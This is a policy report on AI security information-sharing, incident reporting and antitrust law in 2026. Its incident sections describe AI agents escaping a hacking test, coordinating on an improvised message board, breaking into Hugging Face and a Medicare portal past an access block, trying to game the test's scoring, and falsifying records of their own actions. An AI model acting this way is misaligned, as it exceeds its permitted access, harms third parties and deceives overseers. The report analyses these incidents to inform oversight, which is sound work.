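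Its argument is convincing for attacks that merely use AI. A bank has to block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and the banks' ISAC is the right place to discuss such emails. The argument is weaker for attacks on models and for agents that escape from a test. The evidence for those is in the logs of a few developers, and most ISAC members would not know what to do with it. A small AI group that included the developers and CAISI, and passed its warnings to the existing ISACs, would cover both cases without a large new organisation. The group could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum if the Forum admitted the missing companies.

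In the meantime, developers can follow CISA's voluntary AI playbook of January 2025, which also covers cooperation with foreign partners. The playbook relies on existing legal protections, so a company that followed it during one of the Act's lapses would have had less protection than usual.

### Gold Eagle

The most ambitious arrangement is a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Executive Order 14409 required it, and the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it together. The government set it up because a model can find flaws much faster than people can repair them, and because several companies searching the same popular program may all report the same flaw.

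A developer or infrastructure company tells Gold Eagle about a flaw that its model has found. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real, combines duplicate reports and decides how urgent it is. It then informs the software's maker through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), engineers from industry and government work together to choose and fix the most serious flaws. If a person found the flaw, companies still report it directly to VINCE. They report actual attacks elsewhere.

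If the engineers really do repair flaws together, Gold Eagle goes well beyond exchanging warnings and is one of the few examples of joint work between developers and security agencies. It came about without a mandate on companies. Its task is easier than model testing because nearly everyone benefits from a repaired flaw and nobody has to delay a product. The NSA is a possible exception, since it might prefer to exploit the flaw. The NSA's parent department helps to run the clearinghouse, so companies may wonder whether every flaw they report will reach the people who can fix it.

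Outsiders can't yet judge the results. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the White House declined to name the companies taking part, but that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they include developers of open-source AI models. The August testing framework is less inclusive because it leaves out open models.

Gold Eagle also depends on the expiring Act. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration itself regarded the programme as fundamentally at risk without the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Mondaq suggests that contracts with participants could replace some of the protection. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it can't stop a customer from suing. An agency also can't use a contract to exempt itself from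 public-records laws.

Two newer ideas would fill other gaps. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, utilities and similar companies to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. In Congress, two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. MeriTalk reports that the bill would have NIST run a roundtable where AI companies and infrastructure operators write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence.

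### Warnings from the government

Companies complain that they give the government more information than they get back. The 2015 Act requires agencies to have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified threat information, but it lets them decide what to share, and they withhold whatever might expose a source.

Agencies get around part of the problem by separating a fact from the way they learned it. A web address may be unclassified even though the operation that uncovered it is secret, so CISA can send it to thousands of companies. But the companies don't get the explanation behind the warning. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service intends to steal a developer's model weights through a contractor's account. In an unclassified warning, officials might tell the company only to check its contractors' access. The company has 400 contractor accounts, and checking them properly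 would stop work for two days. Because it gets vague warnings every week, it may well postpone the job.

An employee with a security clearance could read the full report, but could not repeat it to the engineers who would have to stop work. Agencies would help more by writing each warning around the decision its recipient has to make. In this case, the NSA could name the type of account and say how confident it was, without revealing how it knew. A law could require an agency that has information about a specific threat to a frontier developer to send the developer an unclassified version within a few days, or to record why it could not. An inspector general with clearance could check these records. This duty would also make the exchange of information less one-sided, which might persuade some companies to share more.

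The technology companies' ISAC points out that nothing prevents the government from sharing AI threat intelligence through trusted channels now. The House defence bill would add some pressure to do so. It would require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time, consistent with protecting secrets, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But that ability is of little use if an agency takes three weeks to approve a warning's release.

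Another proposal is to declare AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, recommended this in August, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI companies could then receive threat intelligence tailored to them, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to cover frontier models one day but predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads. He is probably right about the fight, since the Commerce Department and the security agencies fought over model testing in May.

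All of these channels need staff to send warnings and staff to act on them. Daniel says that CISA has been issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanations to only some of the software flaws it lists, and he blames cuts to staff and funding. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also suspended funding for the ISAC that serves state and local governments. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, objected in a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026) that towns and rural districts had no clear way to learn about flaws that frontier models were finding in their systems. Hackers attacked water systems in several states that summer. A developer might warn the federal government within an hour about a flaw its model found in a common type of water pump, but a town with one part-time computer technician would still need someone to call and explain which valve to shut.

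## Reporting incidents

Incident reports are harder for companies to share than threat information, which mostly describes what attackers are doing, because they often describe the sender's own mistake. In 2026 AI agents at several developers broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. California had the only American law in force on reporting such incidents, and state officials concluded that it did not apply.

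### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What people knew | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know about the board |
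| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | JFrog, the maker of the software |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Nobody |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had found the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible | Law enforcement and the public |
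| 17 July | OpenAI had heard about the breach | Hugging Face, to ask as a customer whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | The public |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. The serious delay came earlier, in the eight weeks or so between the first sighting of the message board and the call to Hugging Face. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

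Hugging Face also had trouble getting help. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. A good reporting system would give victims a number to call at each developer, where someone could quickly verify their identity and lift such restrictions.

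### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. The reviewers report that they worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided more records, bringing the total to about 1,300.

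The review corrected OpenAI's public account of the incident, which describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. The test's designers would not have removed that aim by hiding the answers better.

OpenAI set narrow terms for the review, however. The reviewers could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They could not investigate how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who praises the report but says it hardly discusses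 OpenAI's organisational failures.

The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this influenced some of their decisions while drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation requires investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. Starting that way is sensible, provided that the company cannot end the investigation there.

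### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, during the review it had begun after the Hugging Face breach.

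OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company emailed a public mailbox where researchers usually report software flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, informed the country's cybersecurity centre on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of the intrusion the following weekend and announced it on 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

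Nobody appears to have noticed the intrusion for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days without telling the victim. The remaining two weeks of delay occurred within the Australian government, so an earlier email would have shortened only part of the delay.

The damage was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. But the government had not detected the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

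Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. That is understandable but a poor reason for a month's silence, since Services Australia held the portal's records and could have helped establish the facts. Kwon admitted as much, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

OpenAI's practice has since improved. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It also told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. No new law had required the change, though anger in Australia probably contributed to it. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would support because it would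 set clear expectations.

### The disclosures that followed

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not prove their agents had behaved properly. Meta disclosed an incident of its own within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

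Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude's intrusions happened in badly configured tests dating back to April, so the earliest victim may have waited about three months for an explanation. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters. That month Reuters also linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

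One company's disclosure seems to have led others to search their records. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face breach the company reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none. If OpenAI had reported its agents' escape onto the internet in May, its competitors might have started looking two months sooner.

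Outside contractors also run tests for developers. A reporting law should specify who must report incidents in these tests, because otherwise the contractor and the developer may each wait for the other to do it.

### Would the law have required a report?

The table shows how each rule would have applied to the Hugging Face case if it had been in force, with deadlines counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

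| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, so 4 August | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Effective January 2027 | A state office | 72 hours, so 23 July | Probably not, because it uses California's definition |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, but without fines until August | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so 25 July | Probably, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
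| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Pending in Congress | The federal government | 15 days, so 4 August | Doubtful, because it excludes structured testing |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not yet created | The federal government | None set | Unknown |

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

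KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena have the better reading, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against set targets, not to provoke deception. They doubt that the breach showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, and in July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

METR and Redwood answered part of that question on 26 August. They found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and had falsified, on a small scale, about 7 per cent of the records reviewed. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI. But the evidence became public 22 days after California's deadline would have passed, and only because OpenAI had invited the reviewers. Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, had already told state legislators on 10 August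 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A company or an official applying this definition needs the results of an investigation to decide whether to report an incident, even though the incident should prompt the investigation in the first place.

California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since the office would learn little from reports of stolen laptops. But few people would put a stolen laptop in the same class as AI agents that escape from a test and break into another company. Even OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

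The European rule fits the case better. Signatories of the code of practice, including OpenAI, promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise updates while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its end. The main doubt is whether the rule covers the unreleased research model that powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because the Act mostly covers models on the European market. The duty would apply most clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

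The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion of structured testing could exempt the incidents that made reporting urgent in 2026. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a standard test with fixed tasks and a scoring program. The government could reply that the test did not include Hugging Face's servers. Congress could avoid this argument by ending the exclusion as soon as an agent enters a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

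As for the Super Intelligence Force, its committee on reporting and response had published no rule by early December.

What triggers a report matters more than how many days the developer has to file it. All the deadlines in the table would have fallen after the damage was done. If a law had required a report within 72 hours whenever an agent escaped its permitted environment, OpenAI would have had to report by about 29 May. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An agency might not have read it in time. But whoever wrote the report would have had to find out what the agents were doing on the message board, and OpenAI's leaders might then have learned about it before they restarted the tests.

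### The cyber incident law of 2022

Congress passed a broader reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in March 2022. Companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care must report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law shields these reports from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use them. CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report.

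The law's reporting requirements don't take effect until CISA writes a rule saying which companies and incidents they cover. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and many companies objected that it went too far. The final rule was due in October 2025 but wasn't finished by then, and CISA moved the target to May 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

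California avoided this delay by putting its definition in the statute, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it. But the definition was too narrow for the first big test. A federal AI law could combine the two methods. Congress could itself require, from a fixed date, a report whenever a developer's agent enters someone else's system without permission, and let an agency add or remove other categories later. Arnold and Llerena also want officials to be able to adjust the definition, because an event that is alarming today may be routine and well understood in two years.

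The 2022 law also makes the victim responsible for reporting. This works for a ransom demand, which a victim can hardly miss, but Services Australia did not know it had anything to report. Hugging Face found the intrusion but could not name the developer. An AI law therefore has to require reports from the developer, which can search its own records for what its agents did.

### How pilots report mistakes to NASA

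On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way to Dulles airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

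The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports in 1976. It has since received more than two million.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An analyst may call the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the pilot's name from the report and sends back a dated slip as proof that the pilot filed it. If the analysts see a danger, such as a confusing chart, they alert the people who can fix it. They also publish anonymous reports so that other crews can learn from them.

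The slip gives the pilot limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation by other means, it may still record the violation but will normally impose no penalty, as long as the pilot filed within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot also loses the protection if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly, and NASA learns of near misses that nobody else would have noticed.

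The same bargain would suit cases where an agent escapes from a test without harming anyone. Under it, OpenAI could have reported the events of May and June to a neutral body and been protected from fines for them. It would have had no protection for the breach of Hugging Face, which resembles an accident. If the company had not reported the earlier events, it would have faced penalties for those as well.

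Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but there are so few frontier developers that an expert could often guess the company from the details. Whoever receives the reports would need to combine several before publishing anything, or agree on the wording with the sender. Anonymous reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

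It isn't obvious who should take NASA's role and receive the reports. CAISI cannot punish companies either, but they might not trust it to be neutral after the June export controls on Mythos and Fable, and METR depends on the companies' consent. A federally funded research centre with a legal guarantee that it need not hand reports to regulators would probably be the safest choice.

### What a useful report contains

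The first notice should be short and go to the victim as well as the government. It should say which system the agent entered and when, whether the intrusion is still going on, which passwords or files the agent may have taken, and whom to call. Hugging Face could have used such a notice to change its credentials and stop searching for an unknown attacker. The notice should go to a staffed security desk, with a copy to the national cybersecurity agency, so that it does not sit unread for five days.

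California asks for little more than the date and a brief description even in the full report. Evaluators need much more to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena would ask:

- how hard it was to escape from the test environment
- what instructions and rewards the model had
- which safeguards the developer had switched off
- how the developer noticed, and how long that took
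- whether similar incidents had happened before

The last question might have been the most valuable one to ask OpenAI in July. An evaluator would also want enough of the records to reproduce the behaviour, and preferably access to the model.

Other developers mainly need to know what to check in their own systems. OpenAI's agents exploited a shared service for delivering software packages, and other companies that give agents a similar service could have inspected theirs within hours. They did not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model, so a one-page warning through the Frontier Model Forum would have been enough.

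Arnold and Llerena suggest that full reports on incidents like this one could have a later deadline, so that engineers can repair the damage first. Two to four weeks seems reasonable. OpenAI published its 37-page technical report 36 days after its first announcement.

### When secrecy is justified

Training methods and unrepaired software flaws should stay secret, as should stolen passwords until their owners have changed them. A victim may also not want to be named in the news. OpenAI allowed the outside reviewers to quote only 30 passages of its agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. This protected the company without hiding what the agents had done.

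*SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. That makes companies more willing to be candid, but the reports are useful only if they reach people who can act on them. California lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena criticise other state provisions that restrict sharing companies' disclosures about their internal use of models, since a state office can do little with a warning about national security.

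Companies should not keep facts about an incident secret just because they are embarrassing. A hacker or competitor could not exploit the date a company first noticed a problem, the date it told the victim or the number of organisations affected. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach were not free to investigate these facts fully. A law could let companies keep sensitive passages confidential for a limited time, perhaps until the flaw is repaired or for 90 days, but require them to publish the dates immediately.

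## Commercial competition and antitrust law

Developers compete for customers, staff and investors, so a company that spends a month testing a model with the government can lose sales. Companies may therefore rush even if they would all prefer to test carefully. If they agree to wait for each other instead, they may break antitrust law, which limits what competitors can agree on.

### Why two careful developers may both rush

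In a simplified example, developers A and B have each finished a model. Each can either spend a month testing it with a government evaluator or release it immediately. The points in the table represent expected profit, taking into account the accidents that testing would prevent. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
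| **A releases** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by testing too but 10 by releasing, because it wins customers while B waits. If B releases, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by releasing. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more points by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both tested.

If a law imposes a 3-point fine on any developer that skips the test, releasing without testing brings A only 7 if B tests and 2 if B doesn't. A then does better by testing in both cases. The same is true for B, so both test and get 8. Any fine above 2 points has this effect.

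A competitor that the law does not cover, such as a foreign company or one just below the law's threshold, might release its own model during the month and take customers from both A and B. If this cuts the value of joint testing to 4 each, both companies would prefer no mandate, since they would then release at once and get 5. Developers that had asked for compulsory tests might start lobbying against them. The fine might also have to rise, because if a developer that broke the law could still earn 10 while the other waited, only a penalty above 6 would deter it.

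Developers face this choice with every new model, which makes cooperation easier. If A releases early today, B may refuse to wait next time. A then gains 2 points now but loses 3 on each later model, so waiting can be the better choice even without a fine. But A has to be able to see whether B really tested. An unspoken understanding to wait is also hard to keep when many companies compete closely. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, counts at least five frontier labs and says that one overtakes another every week. He calls this a blessing, and for customers it probably is.

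In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks without any promise from its competitors, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It continued its smaller experiments, which will make up some of the lost time. This shows that a company can slow down alone, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay that asked Congress to bind all AI developers.

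### What antitrust law forbids

A and B could solve this by promising each other that they will both test, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that independently decides to delay its own model does not violate it.

Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*. If two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, a court will condemn the agreement without asking whether they wanted to reduce waste. The same applies to fixing prices and dividing up customers. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If the two bakeries share a delivery van, a court would ask whether the van saves money and whether sharing it makes them compete less.

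An agreement to delay new models looks more like a restriction on output than joint safety testing does, because it limits what customers can buy. Courts sometimes weigh the reasons for such restrictions instead of condemning them automatically. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, because sports teams cannot compete without some common rules. It still struck the limits down. AI developers would find it harder to claim this exception because they can sell models without common rules.

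Public safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned engineers from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who argued that a race between them was too dangerous would be making nearly the same claim. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost could owe customers three times the harm it had caused them, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of an agreement between developers.

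The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but rivals may not follow. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's product. A formal agreement among the companies would be the most reliable option and the most likely to be illegal per se. Felstead points out that features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

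One of OpenAI's existing commitments could raise antitrust problems. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the other company would have to consent to the help, which might then count as an agreement to restrict output.

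Private plaintiffs have already tried such an argument. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and the heads of three competitors publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in San Francisco. They allege that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his competitors' posts accepted it, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). They also claim possible harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim looks weak because praising an essay is very different from promising to hold back a product. Still, the case shows company lawyers how quickly public discussion of safety can lead to a lawsuit.

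### Guidelines, opinions and the research-venture law

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines for companies on working with competitors. The guidelines explained how officials would judge a joint project and described some types of project that were unlikely to cause concern. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated, and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

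In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. Just Security reports that several research groups, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, asked for a section on AI security. Meanwhile, officials gave companies mixed signals. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he did not want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that by September his successor, Stanley Woodward, was offering meetings to any frontier lab with a concern, and that the department was considering guidance.

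A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it would challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for a similar advisory opinion. Either often takes months. That may be acceptable for a yearly testing programme, but a researcher who finds that a method for defeating safeguards also works on a competitor's model needs to know within a day whether she may call the competitor.

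The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures that notify the government. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. But the law suits organised projects with contracts and named members better than a phone call between two engineers. It also excludes agreements to limit output, so it does not protect companies that want to delay a release together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the protection only partial for this reason. Felstead suggests that Congress extend the protection to limits that are tied to a specific danger, last for a fixed time and have outside review.

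New guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though they might influence a judge, as Mondaq notes. In 2014 the agencies wrote that companies could share information about cyber threats, but companies were still nervous, and Congress gave them a statutory exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers do it openly with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it secretly by opening accounts under false names, asking millions of carefully chosen questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The competitor doesn't need access to the original model's weights.

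Senator Schiff's office reports in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could reach, so the copying becomes obvious only when someone connects the accounts.

Copying a model's skills is a security problem as well as a commercial one because the copy may not have the original's safeguards. A developer can monitor and block users of its own service, but anyone can download a copy with open weights and run it without those checks. Training the copy to refuse dangerous requests does little to help, since a user can cheaply undo that training.

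AI developers could detect more suspicious activity by sharing information. If one developer noticed 500 accounts asking similar questions from a few network addresses, it could send the addresses to its competitors so they could search for the same pattern. It could also send digital fingerprints of the questions, which would let competitors check whether they had received the same text without seeing what any customer had written.

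Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the Forum's members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement had evidently not settled their lawyers' doubts.

The members were probably too cautious about identification, which closely resembles the cyber threat sharing that the antitrust agencies approved in 2014. They had better reasons to hesitate over countermeasures. If they all refused to serve the same suspicious customer, the customer might call it a boycott. They could also delay copying by offering new models only to trusted customers at first. One company gains little by doing this alone when a Chinese lab can copy a comparable model from its rival, but if the companies did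 it together, they would limit output.

It is hard to tell how much protection better cooperation would give the American lead. Meserole said that foreign models used to be 12 to 18 months behind and are now 4 to 6 months behind, partly because of distillation. UK AISI compared the hacking ability of open and closed models and found a smaller change, with the gap narrowing from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of copying from that of the Chinese labs' own research. The Forum's members also lose sales to cheap copies, so they have both a commercial and a security reason to want an exemption.

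### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they work together on six kinds of risk. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026.

| Risk | A case it might cover |
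|---|---|
| Theft, distillation or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security | A foreign lab copies a model that is good at hacking |
| Substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A model guides a user through making a pathogen |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
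| A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or stop an AI system | Agents hide their actions from the developer |
| AI that improves AI by itself and so creates one of the dangers above | A model trains a successor that can evade monitoring |
| Weak protection against unauthorised access that creates such a danger or benefits one of the four countries | A hidden flaw lets a spy copy a model's weights |

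The July bill would protect two kinds of cooperation on these risks. Companies could exchange information and help, including staff and software. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing, use or release if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. The U.S. House of Representatives' June *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* referred only to exchanging information and assistance to coordinate such delays, not to the agreements themselves.

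In a hypothetical case, three developers find that their new models can attack power companies, and agree to hold them back for 60 days while CAISI finishes its tests. They describe the danger and the delay to the Justice Department and stop their releases. A customer then sues, claiming that the developers wanted another two months of full-price sales from their old models. The developers would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving another purpose. An email in which a sales manager welcomed the extra revenue could damage that defence, so a nervous lawyer might still advise against the delay.

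This burden of proof is a serious safeguard. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their case. Even if they proved it, the department could have the arrangement stopped by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall, for example by delaying a model that defenders needed. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

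The rules on notice are weaker. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require approval, so the developers could stop their releases on the same day they send notice. It also does not limit how long a delay can last. The notice would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a product was late. Publishing the names of the companies and the delay's end date would reveal little that an attacker could use.

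The bill's protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts. Excluding boycotts could hinder joint action against distillation, since a joint refusal to serve a suspicious customer might count as one. Companies could exchange the list of suspicious customers and decide separately whom to block, or treat the refusal as a limit on use and notify the Justice Department. The exclusions do not mention agreements to delay, so the main protection against abuse of these agreements is the requirement to prove an exclusive security purpose. Writing in Just Security, people who developed the proposal at the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors consider abuse highly unlikely, but theirs is not an independent view.

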